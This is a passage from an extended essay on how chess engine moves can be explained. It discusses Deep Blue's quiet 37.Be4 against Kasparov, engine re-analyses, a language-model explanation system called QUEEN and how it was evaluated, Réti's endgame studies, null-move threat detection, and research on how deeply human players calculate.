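| Bishop | c2 | d6 |
| Pawns | a4, b4, c3, d5, f5, g2, h3 | a6, b5, c4, e5, f6, g7, h6 |

Material is level. White has a passed pawn on d5, and both white rooks are behind the a-pawn, where they can use the a-file if it opens.

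### The move everyone expected

According to The Independent, everyone expected 36.Qb6. The queen attacks the undefended bishop on d6, and White also threatens 37.axb5. Black can protect the bishop with 36...Rd8. White then takes a pawn with 37.axb5, Black attacks the queen with 37...Rab8, and White takes a second pawn with 38.Qxa6.

But Black can then play 38...e4. This opens the diagonal from the bishop on d6 to h2, beside White's king, and clears e5 for Black's queen. White's bishop can't safely take the pawn, because the queen on e8 would recapture. White is two pawns ahead but has to defend.

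Deep Blue played 36.axb5 axb5 37.Be4. The pawn exchange commits White to little, since 37.Qb6 is still possible afterwards. The main decision is the quiet move 37.Be4. The bishop on e4 stops Black's e-pawn from advancing, so the black bishop stays shut in behind the pawn and the black queen cannot use e5. Kasparov exchanged a pair of rooks, defended for another seven moves and resigned after 45.Ra6, with material still level.

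A player who asks "why not win the pawns?" can therefore be told in one sentence that taking them lets Black push the e-pawn, which the bishop move prevents. Showing this on a board takes six plies. It is harder to establish whether this is the full explanation, and Kasparov was asking a different question at the time.

### Kasparov's suspicion and the computer's records

After the third game, Kasparov suggested that people might have been choosing moves for Deep Blue. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), a match report by two computer scientists from outside the IBM team, gives his reasoning. He felt he knew how computers played, and that only the world's best players could find 37.Be4. Yet at the end of that game, the same machine had allowed what he called an easy draw, which he also missed when he resigned.

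Members of his own camp thought much the same. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich recall in *A new era* that winning pawns with the queen seemed to suit a computer better. Deep Blue had played for material in the first game, and the contrast made them suspicious.

Kasparov asked to see the computer's log, especially for game 2. According to a news report from the time, reposted anonymously as *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, IBM agreed to leave a copy with a neutral party, and the team's leader, Chung-Jen Tan, denied that any human had helped the computer during the games.

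Kasparov wanted to know why Deep Blue chose the bishop move over the queen move. Anyone can check on a board which move is better, but he needed a record of what the program had computed to learn why it made that choice.

According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue originally chose Qb6, but the move "failed low". An engine usually begins each deeper search with a guessed range for the score, based on the previous depth. If the best move so far scores below that range, it fails low, and the engine has to search that move and the others again. Schaeffer and Plaat say the search showed that Qb6 won material but gave Black a good deal in return. They add that Be4 kept the material gains without the drawbacks. The claim about Be4 can't be literally right, because Deep Blue had gained no material after 37.Be4 and never did.

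Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, gave a more limited account when Price questioned him after a presentation (Price, 1998, *Deep Blue -- Part II*). Hsu said the processors had been examining axb5 alongside Qb6 the whole time, but axb5 reached the top of the list only when the program rejected Qb6 at the last minute. He didn't know why the program had rejected it. The computer's logs were fairly basic and could not record what every chess processor was doing.

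This account is second-hand, and the sources disagree about which move Deep Blue spent so long on. Schaeffer and Plaat report that it thought for about 15 minutes before 37.Be4. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place the long think at its thirty-fifth move, the capture on d6. In *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, Mader (2006) reports that the logs IBM published show almost seven minutes on 36.axb5, though he was not certain that he was reading them correctly. He found it odd that the logs appeared about three years after the match. People outside IBM had seen some of the output earlier, because Price asked Hsu in May 1998 about how the programmer Amir Ban had read the printouts. Hsu thought that Ban had misread them.

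The log is more reliable on timing, since the others wrote from memory or from the audience's side of the match. Hsu agrees with Schaeffer and Plaat on the main point, that the program preferred Qb6 until late in its search and then dropped it. Neither account gives the line that lowered the move's score. A faithful explanation of Deep Blue's choice can therefore say only that the program dropped Qb6 because its score fell. Any further explanation has to come from studying the position.

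### The score of 36.Qb6 at greater depth

Mader ran two commercial engines of the day, Fritz 9 and Deep Shredder 9, on the position before move 36, for 21 and 47 hours respectively. Both kept 36.Qb6 as their first choice throughout, but their evaluations of it fell as they searched longer, and the lines they printed changed.

| Engine and depth | Line after 36.Qb6 | Score in pawns |
|---|---|---|
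| Fritz 9, depth 14 | 36...Bc7 37.Qe6+, with an exchange of queens | +1.71 |
| Fritz 9, depth 16 | 36...Rd8 37.Be4 | +1.81 |
| Fritz 9, depth 18 | 36...Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4 | +1.24 |
| Fritz 9, depth 24 | 36...Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qf2 axb5 39.Be4 | +1.04 |
| Deep Shredder 9, depth 23 | 36...Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4 | +1.35 |
| Deep Shredder 9, depth 29 | 36...Qe7 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qe3 axb5 39.Ra6 | +0.52 |

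Fritz's score had briefly reached +2.00 at depth 15 before falling to +1.04. By the Lichess formula, that is a drop in winning chances from 68% to 59%. The output also marks two of the drops, at depths 17 and 18, as searches that failed low, the same event Schaeffer and Plaat describe in Deep Blue.

Black's push of the e-pawn is only the sixth ply after White's decision, and grandmasters in the audience expected it. Fritz first included it in its main line at depth 18. It could reach the move at much lower depths, but it didn't search far enough past the push to find what Black gains from it. Once it did, it also found an improvement for White. In its deepest line, White's queen goes to b6, White takes on b5, and the queen then retreats to f2 without taking the pawn on a6. Black recaptures on b5, and White plays the bishop to e4.

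The resulting position is almost the one that Deep Blue reached. Only Black's queen and one rook are placed differently, each by one square. So the one-sentence answer needs a correction. It explains why White shouldn't take both pawns, but it doesn't show that 36.Qb6 is a bad move, because White can still put the bishop on e4 later.

Mader drew a more suspicious conclusion from his runs. He estimated that Deep Blue had examined some 55 billion positions in its seven minutes. Shredder and Fritz had both examined more than that, with methods he considered better, and neither chose 36.axb5. Shredder ranked it second and Fritz fourth. But a third engine, Rybka 3, did choose it after four and a half days, with a score of +0.80 and the continuation 36...axb5 37.Be4. Corbit posted that run in *Deep Blue*, on a forum for chess programmers. Engines with different evaluations differ on the order of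 White's moves here.

They disagree much less about move 37. In the same forum thread, one run of Stockfish 14.1 scores 37.Be4 at +2.28 and 37.Qb6 at +0.64, a difference of about 14 percentage points in winning chances by the Lichess formula. Another contributor ran Rebel 8.0, a 1996 program for home computers, in an emulator for an hour, and it chose 37.Be4. An old version of Fritz did not. An hour on a modern machine may equal many hours in 1996, so this doesn't prove that a player at home could have got the move during the match. But it counts against Kasparov's claim, made shortly afterwards, that no other program could judge the position correctly.

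Kasparov later withdrew the accusation. He writes in his memoir *Deep Thinking*, in a passage quoted in Corbit's thread, that he owes the Deep Blue team an apology and that the engine on his laptop slightly favours 37.Be4 within ten seconds.

### What remains once the pawns are accounted for

Stockfish's line for 37.Be4 is 39 plies long. The players exchange one pair of rooks, nobody wins a pawn, and White's king moves towards the centre and back. At the end White's pawn goes to g4 and the score is still +2.28. A reader who plays through the line learns that White keeps control, but not how White wins.

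Of everything said about this position, only the blockade of the e-pawn clearly separates the two moves. The Independent mentions White's passed pawn on d5 and the chance of attacking b5, and Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich name the open a-file as the route into Black's position. These features help explain why White stands better, but the passed pawn and the open a-file are also there after 37.Qb6, so they cannot explain the choice between the two moves.

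The contrast therefore explains much of the decision but little of the score. A player who understands it will know not to rush to win the pawns, and could use the idea in another game. That player would still not know why Stockfish 14.1 rates a position with equal material and no threats as worth more than two pawns, or what to play next.

Deep Blue's win doesn't settle the matter either. Schaeffer and Plaat report that Kasparov resigned in a drawn position, since he could have given perpetual check, an endless series of checks that White cannot escape. In the forum thread, Robert Hyatt recalls that proving the draw took a whole night on every computer he and others had. Uri Blass doubts that the draw exists and offers to play White's side. If it does exist, Deep Blue's later moves let the advantage slip, so the draw is not evidence against move 37.

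### Three ways a "why not?" question can end

The same procedure works for any rejected move. A reader can play that move on a board, let the engine find the best reply, and follow the line until the position is quiet. The reader can then do the same with the engine's own move and compare the two final positions and the two scores.

Sometimes the foil loses something that anyone can see. If a player wonders why Black didn't block the check from b5 with the queen in Morphy's game, showing the capture that wins the queen can settle the question at once.

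The case against 36.Qb6 is short only if the play after it is also forcing, but White still has a choice at every turn. The line with ...e4 refutes the queen move only if White has to take the second pawn, and Fritz's deepest line shows that White need not. Black would also need an answer to the retreat and to everything else White might try at that point.

The case for 37.Qb6 also depends on how Black defends. Corbit followed the move through an exchange of all the rooks and then the queens, to an endgame with only bishops and pawns. Rybka scored that endgame at +3.50 for White after 50 hours, which makes 37.Qb6 look better than 37.Be4. But Black can decline to exchange the last rooks on move 39 and play the queen to f8, as in Stockfish's line, and White's advantage is then only +0.64.

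In other cases the foil works but gains less, and winning the pawns against Kasparov is one of them. No engine cited here evaluates Qb6 as losing, on either move. White is better after it and, by Stockfish's evaluation, much better after 37.Be4. An explanation of this kind has to say what the better move keeps or prevents, and how convincing it is depends on how much the reader thinks that is worth. A beginner who doesn't see why the e-pawn matters, as a grandmaster would at once, may reasonably prefer to win two pawns.

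The third possibility is that the gap is too small to explain. Bhaskar and colleagues collected 1,000 positions in which at least five moves came within three percentage points of the best one. They compared the choices of Leela Chess Zero's network with those of QUEEN, their own model, which reads that network's internal signals. The two picked the same move in 46.2% of the positions. In 14.7%, QUEEN's move was not among the network's first five. When two strong and closely related programs differ this often, there may be no explanation for why one of them played its first choice and not its third beyond the way each was trained, although a person could probably still give a plausible reason.

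There is no sharp line between the last two cases. By Stockfish's figures and the ten-point threshold from the puzzle tests, 37.Qb6 is a mistake that should be explained to a player. But one move earlier, Fritz and Shredder would have shown the same player Qb6 as the best move.

### Which move should be the foil

The foil should be the move the player has in mind, which may not be the engine's second choice. At move 37, Stockfish's second choice would have worked as the foil, because it was Qb6. At move 36, a player who watched the game might have asked Fritz, "why Qb6 and not Deep Blue's move?" Deep Blue's move was Fritz's fourth choice, so comparing Qb6 with the second choice would not have answered the question.

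The foil should be a move that the person asking would have considered. Grandmasters asked about 36.Qb6 because it makes two threats and wins pawns, and they expected a machine to take them. A weaker player might ask about a move that loses a piece in two plies. The explanation should then address that move, even though the engine may rank it thirtieth, and it will probably be short.

People who ask about a move often have a plan in mind too. "Why not win the pawns?" means 36.Qb6 followed by two captures. The reply about the e-pawn fully answers the question for that plan, but not for 36.Qb6 followed by the bishop move. So it helps to ask what the player meant to do next before answering.

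Explaining why Deep Blue played 36.axb5 rather than 36.Qb6 does not show that 36.axb5 was the best move. White had 33 legal moves, so 31 other alternatives remain. For example, a reader could reasonably ask why White didn't play 36.Be4 at once, without exchanging pawns first, and the comparison with 36.Qb6 does not help answer that. Annotators usually discuss only the one or two alternatives a reader might want to play, which is reasonable as long as they claim no more than they have shown. Later cases use other kinds of contrast, comparing whole groups of positions, and endgame moves by their distance from mate.

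### QUEEN, a program trained to explain rejected moves

QUEEN, which a group at Princeton presented in October 2026, produces contrasts automatically. It joins a Leela network, which plays very strongly without any search, to a small language model. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained the connection between the two on questions with checkable answers, such as which piece stands on a square, or which captures are possible after a given series of moves. They then seeded the model with about 8,600 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol and improved it in rounds. One round goes like this:

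1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish finds that all three are mistakes, its own best move replaces the worst.
2. The model explains each of the three positions that follow, from the opponent's side.
3. If one of those explanations recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position, which the model evidently doesn't understand yet.
4. Otherwise a second language model merges the three texts into one explanation of the first position. It has to recommend the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest score, describe what is wrong with the other two, and add no chess of its own.
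5. The researchers discard the result if its line is worse than the model's original one, and train the model on the rest.

Step 4 applies the backward step of minimax to paragraphs. The reason against a rejected move comes from the explanation of the position after it, just as the score of B in the first section's table came from Black's reply B2.

The model's playing strength rose over seven rounds from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess rating scale, where the median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 in fast games. On the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201. Each rating is based on 32 games and has an uncertainty of perhaps 80 points, so the dip from 2539 to 2434 after the fifth round may be due to chance, but the overall rise of 915 points is much larger than that uncertainty.

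The three moves in step 1 are the model's own candidates, so they become good moves as the model improves, and a tempting blunder may never come up. Bhaskar and colleagues addressed this in a separate version of QUEEN, whose first explanations came from a program that filled in templates. For these explanations, they added moves from Maia, a family of networks trained to predict what people of a given rating will play. They used the Maia for players rated 1100 and included replies to its moves, so that the text could show why a plausible human move fails.

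The template program also distinguishes two of the outcomes described above. It marks a line as refuted or suboptimal if one of its moves loses ten percentage points or more. If another line is merely preferable, it marks the line as "superseded", but only after the text has presented every reply that the comparison depends on. Even then, the claim covers only the moves in a small tree, which starts with about 40 positions. This version rose from 2115 to 2497 over its first three rounds of improvement. The main version, which reached 2697, used neither Maia nor these rules.

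Examples from the two versions show how much a contrast can depend on one unforced move. Both recommend 13.Qc2 in the same middlegame position, and both consider the pawn advance 13.e4. In the main version's text, Black responds to 13.e4 by exchanging pawns and playing a knight to g4, where it attacks White's bishop on f2. White then moves the queen, and Black takes the bishop and ends up slightly better. In the other version's text, White moves the bishop to g3 instead, and the game is about equal. A reader who thought of the bishop move would find QUEEN's case against 13.e4 much weaker.

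The main version's text also describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. This error doesn't affect the recommended move, much as o3's false reasons often didn't affect its moves in the puzzles.

### How the explanations were judged

Bhaskar and colleagues assessed QUEEN's explanations in three ways. The first used playing strength as a proxy for the accuracy of the recommended move. The second counted how often the predicted best line contained no mistake. QUEEN's line was free of mistakes in 66.6% of 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, compared with 63.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. They treat an accurate line as evidence that the model can tell similar moves apart. This is indirect evidence at best, because a perfect line for the chosen move may contain nothing about the rejected one.

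A single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the wording from 1 to 5 with access to Stockfish's three best lines.

| Explanations by | Moves and variations | Concepts and motifs | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |

The judge rated QUEEN's variations as sound as those of the larger models, but its statements about motifs as clearly worse. On the judge's scale for concepts, a 3 means the explanation is generally right but has serious errors about patterns in the position, and a 2 means it consists mostly of such errors. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Merging three texts improves the tree of moves, but a false motif in one of them can carry over into the merged explanation.

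The judge had also written some of the explanations it was scoring, as well as the texts that QUEEN was first trained on. It gave its own explanations the highest score for concepts. That score may well be right, but it would have been more convincing from a judge that wasn't scoring its own work.

Bhaskar and colleagues say that the mark for variations should reflect whether an explanation covers the reasonable alternatives. But on the scale given to the judge for that mark, an explanation loses points for illegal and mistaken moves and not for leaving out the move a reader would ask about. It could therefore leave out that move and still score well on variations. Explaining why an alternative is worse earns credit under fluency, along with grammar.

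Bhaskar and colleagues report no ratings by human readers and no test of whether players choose better moves after reading QUEEN's text. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, students gained much less from written solutions than o3 did, so marks from a language model are a poor guide to what a person would learn.

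## A quiet move with a short justification: Réti's endgame study of 1921

Like Deep Blue's bishop move, the first move of a famous endgame study by Richard Réti, a leading player of the 1920s, attacks nothing. No line of play fully accounted for the score of Deep Blue's move, but a single sentence explains Réti's. An endgame study is a composed position with a task for the solver. In this one, White moves first and has to draw.

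| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | h8 | a6 |
| Pawn | c6 | h5 |

Black's pawn needs four moves to queen on h1, and White's king is too far away to catch it. Black's king can easily stop White's pawn. Hornecker (2019), in *Ready for Reti*, remarks that the position looks completely lost even to a beginner who doesn't count moves.

White draws with 1.Kg7. After 1...h4 2.Kf6, Black can either go after White's pawn or push his own.

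| Black's second move | White's reply | How play continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2...Kb6 | 3.Ke5 | 3...Kxc6 4.Kf4 h3 5.Kg3 h2 6.Kxh2, and no pawns remain |
| 2...Kb6 | 3.Ke5 | 3...h3 4.Kd6 h2 5.c7 h1=Q 6.c8=Q, with a queen each |
| 2...h3 | 3.Ke7 | 3...h2 4.c7 Kb7 5.Kd7, and both pawns become queens |

### Counting the king's moves

A king can move diagonally, so one step can take it both a row down the board and a file across. The table compares Réti's walk with a straight chase down the h-file. The square d6 matters because the king can protect White's advancing pawn from there.

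| White moves made | Réti's walk | Moves to h1 | Moves to d6 | Straight chase | Moves to h1 | Moves to d6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h8 | 7 | 4 | h8 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | g7 | 6 | 3 | h7 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | f6 | 5 | 2 | h6 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | e5 | 4 | 1 | h5 | 4 | 4 |

Both routes bring the king equally close to h1, but only the diagonal also brings it closer to d6. In the straight chase, 1.Kh7 h4 2.Kh6 h3 3.Kh5 h2 4.Kh4 h1=Q, Black gets a queen without having to move his king. White's king would have to be on the second row by then to take the new queen, but it is on the fourth, two moves late.

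When White's king walks down the diagonal, Black has to spend two moves on White's pawn, one to approach it and one to take it, which gives White the two moves that were missing. Starting along the back row doesn't work, because after 1.Kg8 h4 2.Kf7 Kb6 White's king is still too far from both pawns. The king can walk from h8 to d6 in four moves by nine routes, and only the one through e5 keeps Black's pawn within reach.

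ChessBase's *Understanding before Moving 140* (2023), which presents a lesson by the trainer Herman Grooten, uses the study to illustrate that the shortest distance between two points in chess is not always a straight line. More exactly, the bent route is no longer than the straight one, since the king needs six moves from h8 to h2 whether it goes down the file or through e5.

The explanation therefore fits in one sentence: the diagonal walk approaches both pawns, so if Black takes White's pawn, White's king catches Black's pawn, and if he doesn't, White gets a queen too. This holds for all five of Black's legal replies to 1.Kg7, two of which, the king moves to a5 and b5, let White's pawn through at once. The final positions are also easy to judge, so the move meets both conditions from Morphy's game. The reader only has to know that a position with one queen each, no pawns and no immediate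 way to win a queen is a draw.

Réti also composed a less quiet version. *Pal Benko on Richard Réti's endgames (2)* (Benkö, 2014) gives a setting dated 11 September 1921, with White's king on h5 and black pawns on f6, g7 and h6. White attacks one of the pawns with 1.Kg6, and after 1...h5 the king takes two of them on its way down the diagonal. It reaches e5 on move four, and the position is then identical to the one in the first two rows of the branch table. The captures give a solver more to notice, but White draws for the same reason.

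A similar explanation can be wrong for a similar position. In 1914 Alexander Alekhine, a future world champion, planned such a king walk in an exhibition game in Moscow. His king would attack a bishop on e6 from e5, gain a move when the bishop retreated, and then catch a pawn on the a-file. Hornecker marks the bishop's retreat as a mistake and notes that Black could still win, which Alekhine didn't know. Gaining a move on the bishop therefore explains the draw only if Black makes that mistake.

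### Making one side pass

Someone who has seen Réti's solution can work out the justification from the board. For an engine's move in an unfamiliar position, it helps to ask what the move threatens. *Show Threat* (Lopez, 2004) defines a threat as what a player would do if allowed two moves in a row. A user can find the threat with an engine by making the opponent pass and running the search again. Passing is illegal in chess, but programs use such null moves in their searches, including to detect threats (Chessprogramming wiki, *Null Move*).

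Lopez takes his example from an 1834 game between McDonnell and Labourdonnais, in which Black has just captured a piece on f3 with a bishop. The engine recommends that White take the bishop. When the user presses the X key, the program skips White's turn and the engine shows 20...Bxd1, which wins White's queen and makes the reason for the recommended capture obvious.

Many quiet moves prevent something rather than make a threat. The user can find out what a move prevents by skipping it and letting the opponent play at once. Xmask, in *Practicing the Method of Comparison with engines*, does this with an odd advance of Black's h-pawn to h5 in a position where Black is a piece ahead. If Black passes, two of White's bishop moves score +1.3 and +0.4, but after ...h5 they score −0.8 and −0.7.

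We can tell from these numbers that the pawn move helps, but not why. Xmask therefore plays out one of the lines twice, with and without the pawn on h5, much as Coplan's program did with its parallel lines. Early on, the two evaluations differ by about a pawn. Seven moves later, White is ahead by 4.8 in one version and behind by 4.6 in the other. With the pawn on h5, Black's rook can go to h6, which lets a bishop block a rook check on d6. Xmask adds that the pawn move may have other purposes that this comparison doesn't show.

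This seems a good way to find a hidden reason, though it takes patience. The user has to choose which line to follow, and a different line might reveal a different benefit. The method also works only if the move eventually has a concrete effect.

### When passing hides the point

The null-move test fails in zugzwang, where the harm comes from having to move. Another of Réti's studies, from 1922, has an example.

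| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | g2 | c6 |
| Knight | c2 | none |
| Bishop | none | h6 |
| Pawns | a5, f2 | h2 |

White is to play and win. After 1.Nd4+ Kc5, White ignores the pawn on h2 and plays 2.Kh1. Benkö explains that Black loses the bishop wherever it moves. If it moves to f4, g5, g7 or f8, a knight check on e6 attacks the king and bishop together. A knight check on b3 does the same if it moves to c1 or d2, and White's pawn takes it on e3.

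If Black takes the knight instead, White's a-pawn promotes. If White took the pawn on h2, Black could take the knight and then check on f4 with the bishop, gaining the move the bishop needs to reach b8 and stop the a-pawn.

A user who made Black pass after 2.Kh1 would remove the problem the move creates. According to *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (2008), zugzwang is rare in the middlegame but not unusual in endgames, particularly when a side has only its king and pawns. Programs that save time by trying a pass first therefore avoid doing so in such endings. Lichess lists 64,599 puzzles under zugzwang, about 1% of its collection. Making the opponent pass fails as a test in zugzwang positions, even though their explanations can be as short as Benkö's.

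The user also learns little from a pass when there is no immediate threat. After 1.Kg7 in the 1921 study, a second king move in a row would still not capture or promote anything. The engine will always return a best move after a pass, but that move may be no clearer than the one the user asked about.

### Following one piece

Another tool searches the engine's principal variation for a piece that moves several times in a row and identifies where it ends up. The Lichess user jk_182 tried this in *Finding Threats and Piece Manoeuvres with Engines*, which PranavvarshanAS reposted on Chess.com. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, White often plays a knight from b1 to d2, where it seems to do little. The engine's line later brings the knight to e3 or g3, so the move to d2 is the first step of a manoeuvre. This gives the first move a purpose, though the destination may still need an explanation.

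In Réti's study, this method gives only part of the reason for White's quiet move. If Black takes White's pawn in the reported line, all six of White's moves are king moves and the king ends on h2. That suggests a plan to catch Black's pawn, and a reader may ask why the king didn't go straight there. If the line contains 2...h3 instead, the king goes to e7 and d7 to help its own pawn. A reader needs both lines to see why the king must take the diagonal, but an engine that scores both as draws doesn't choose which to print by how instructive it is.

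The opponent's best defence can keep a plan from appearing in an engine's line. In a 1991 game between Nigel Short and Jan Timman, White won by marching the king up a crowded board from h2 through g3 and f4 to g5, aiming for h6, where it would help give mate. jk_182 expected Stockfish's line to show this march. But after the first two king moves in the line, Black gives up the queen to prevent the mate, so the rest of the march never appears.

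jk_182 suggested making the engine play more human moves for the defender, but thought it even harder to decide which moves are human. A reader proposed something simpler in the discussion below the post: let Black shuffle a bishop between a8 and b7 and see what White does. This combines the two tools by making the defender waste several moves, so that the attacker can carry out the plan. It would show what White wants, though White would still need an answer to a real defence.

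### Hard to find and hard to explain

The quiet moves in Lichess' puzzles all prepare a threat that the opponent can't avoid later. The puzzles therefore exclude quiet moves whose benefit never becomes concrete, such as those that several grandmasters would need to discuss. A quiet-move puzzle should normally have a short explanation once someone knows the answer.

That doesn't make it easy to solve. *Making Noise about Quiet Moves*, an article on Chess.com, says that beginning and intermediate players train themselves to look for checks, captures and threats, and that many never consider quieter alternatives. Strong players can miss them too. In 1914 Siegbert Tarrasch exchanged into a pawn ending against Lasker, believing he was winning. He had only considered White's king returning directly. Lasker, playing White, first moved his king further away to threaten a pawn advance. Tarrasch had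 to spend a move capturing that pawn, and Lasker then brought his king back along a clear diagonal to draw.

Lichess measures a puzzle's difficulty with a rating like a player's, as *Record-Breaking Puzzles on Lichess* explains. *Deep Analysis of Lichess Puzzles* reports an average rating of 1488 for about 5.3 million ordinary puzzles, with a standard deviation of 546, but gives no separate average for quiet moves. Long puzzles are harder than mates in one. An earlier study, *Analysing the 125,262 puzzles in the lichess puzzle set* (2018), also found that harder puzzles need more calculation on average, but the spread was very wide, so the length of the solution accounts for only part of the difficulty.

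One quiet puzzle from the collection, a pawn ending, is rated 2227, about 740 points above that average. Only 20 people had attempted it, so the rating is rough. Black advances a pawn from c5 to c4, fixing a white pawn on c3, and later pushes another pawn to b4. If White takes it, Black's c-pawn can promote; otherwise, Black takes on c3 and promotes the capturing pawn. The idea takes a few sentences to explain, but a solver has to see it before the b-pawn has moved.

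Puzzle ratings for different motifs also suggest that a move can be harder to find without taking longer to explain. The share of puzzles with forks peaks at ratings of 800 to 900, and the share with trapped pieces peaks at around 1600. Yet "this knight attacks two pieces" and "this bishop has no safe square" are equally short explanations. A puzzle rating measures whether people find the moves, not whether they understand the reason afterwards.

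To test that, an experimenter could show players Réti's solution with its explanation, then put Black's pawn on h4 instead of h5 and ask whether White still draws. A player who had only memorised the diagonal walk would probably say yes. Chasing the pawn directly is now three moves too slow, and Black still needs only two moves to take White's pawn, so after 1.Kg7 Kb6 2.Kf6 Kxc6 White's king is one move too late to catch the h-pawn.

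## How far people can follow a best line: positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship

A reader can check every branch of Réti's 1921 study in a few minutes. Engine lines from an ordinary middlegame are often longer and give both sides more choices at each turn, so whether they explain anything depends partly on how much a person can calculate. Psychologists have studied this ability since the 1940s. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025), the physicist Marc Barthelemy estimated how hard the best lines in top-level games are to follow.

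### How deeply players search

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move in an unfamiliar position. His 1946 book compared world-class grandmasters with experts (strong amateurs). According to *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006), the grandmasters chose better moves and decided faster, but they looked about as far ahead as the experts and considered about as many positions.

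That comparison had only five players in each group, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* with 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four skill levels. They had up to 30 minutes to find White's best move in one of de Groot's positions without touching the pieces. The table gives the averages from both studies.

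| Players | Average depth (plies) | Deepest line (plies) | Positions considered | First moves considered | Quality of chosen move (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Groot's grandmasters | 5.4 | 6.8 | 35 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| De Groot's experts | 4.8 | 6.6 | 31 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Swiss masters (rated 2200–2450) | 5.0 | 9.1 | 58 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Swiss experts (2000–2200) | 4.6 | 8.9 | 58 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Swiss class A (1800–2000) | 3.7 | 9.0 | 57 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
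| Swiss class B (1600–1800) | 2.9 | 6.1 | 34 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The psychologist Dennis Holding later estimated the average depths for de Groot's players by dividing the number of positions by the number of lines. Among the Swiss players, average depth rose by about 0.6 ply for every 200 rating points. Charness had found a similar rise of 0.5 ply in 1981, with players rated between 1284 and 2004.

But Charness also followed one Canadian player for nine years, from a rating of 1600 to 2300, and found no significant increase in depth. At half a ply per 200 points, the player should have gained almost two plies. Charness had suggested that depth stops increasing at about expert level. In that case the expected gain would be only one ply, which could be too small to detect in a study of one player.

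How deeply people search also depends on the position. Gobet thinks de Groot's position may have been too easy for masters, since nine plies are enough to see that White is winning. When Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used complex positions instead, stronger players searched much more deeply than weaker ones. Some of the strong masters' figures for depth, speed and number of positions were ten times higher than in earlier studies. Some 70 years after de Groot, Connors, Burns and Campitelli had 22 players think aloud about two positions in *Expertise in complex decision making*. These players searched faster than those in earlier studies, but the study still supported de Groot's overall conclusions.

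A class A player calculated the deepest line in the Swiss experiment, at 23 plies. Gobet suggests that he kept calculating because he could not judge the positions along the way, and stopped only when he reached a very simple endgame. A master who can judge the position after seven plies can stop calculating there.

### Planning in a simpler game

People who think aloud may not mention everything they calculate. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, therefore inferred how far ahead people planned from the moves they chose. In the game they used, two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

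The researchers fitted a search program to each player's moves by adjusting the size of its tree, how readily it dropped poor branches and how often it overlooked a pattern on the board. They defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the fitted program's tree, and found depths of four to six plies.

Thirty people played five sessions each. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, and their ratings rose by 90 points in total. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. Gobet and Waters (2023) note in *Searching for answers* that these results bear on a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead.

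The fitted program plans the first few moves concretely and the later ones more loosely, so a depth of six plies doesn't mean that a player has settled on six definite moves. The estimate of four to six plies falls if the program stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change, though the effect of practice remains.

Language models seem to look less far ahead in the same game. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports average maximum depths of 1.00 to 3.48 plies, depending on the model. These figures come from the models' written reasoning, so they are only roughly comparable with the human ones. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but greater depth made no significant difference after controlling for the number of first moves.

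### One long line or many short ones

A depth of five plies describes only one of the lines a player may have considered. Gobet (2004), in *Role of pattern recognition and search in expert decision making*, estimates that an average middlegame position has about 1.8 billion legal continuations six plies deep. Grandmasters seldom look at more than 100 before choosing a move.

They manage with so few positions because they recognise which moves are worth considering. Gobet and Charness estimate that a master can narrow the choice to three or four plausible moves at each point. Even with three, a tree four plies deep contains 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 positions. Five lines of twenty plies each, with no alternatives, contain 100. So a person can look far ahead only by leaving out most of the plausible replies.

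On a computer screen, anyone can click through the 39 plies that Stockfish gives for Deep Blue's bishop move without having to remember them. Checking replies outside that line takes more work. Examining two other replies at each of Black's nineteen turns, for five plies each, means looking at 190 positions. Gobet and Charness cite an estimate of about four moves a minute for moderately skilled players, so this would take more than three-quarters of an hour. The reader can instead run the engine on each reply, which avoids the calculation but leaves 38 more lines to understand.

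To cope, players return to the same line several times, which de Groot thought compensates for limited memory and lets them apply what they learned in one branch to another. They also leave moves out. In Saariluoma and Hohlfeld's study of strategic positions, about 12% of the moves people considered were null moves. When the researchers relocated a piece so that a combination no longer worked, players skipped even more moves. With nothing forcing to calculate, people apparently think more about where they want their pieces to go and less about each reply.

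### An entropy for the best line

Barthelemy's measure starts from the gap in centipawns between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves. A player's "resolution", D, is the size of gap the player can reliably notice. The chance of finding the better move is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/D))

This gives 50% when the two moves score the same, 73% when the gap equals D, and almost 100% when the gap is many times larger. Barthelemy calculates this chance at every ply of the principal variation, including the opponent's moves, since a player has to predict those as well. The entropy of the line, in bits, is

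S = sum of −log2(1 / (1 + e^(−gap/D)))

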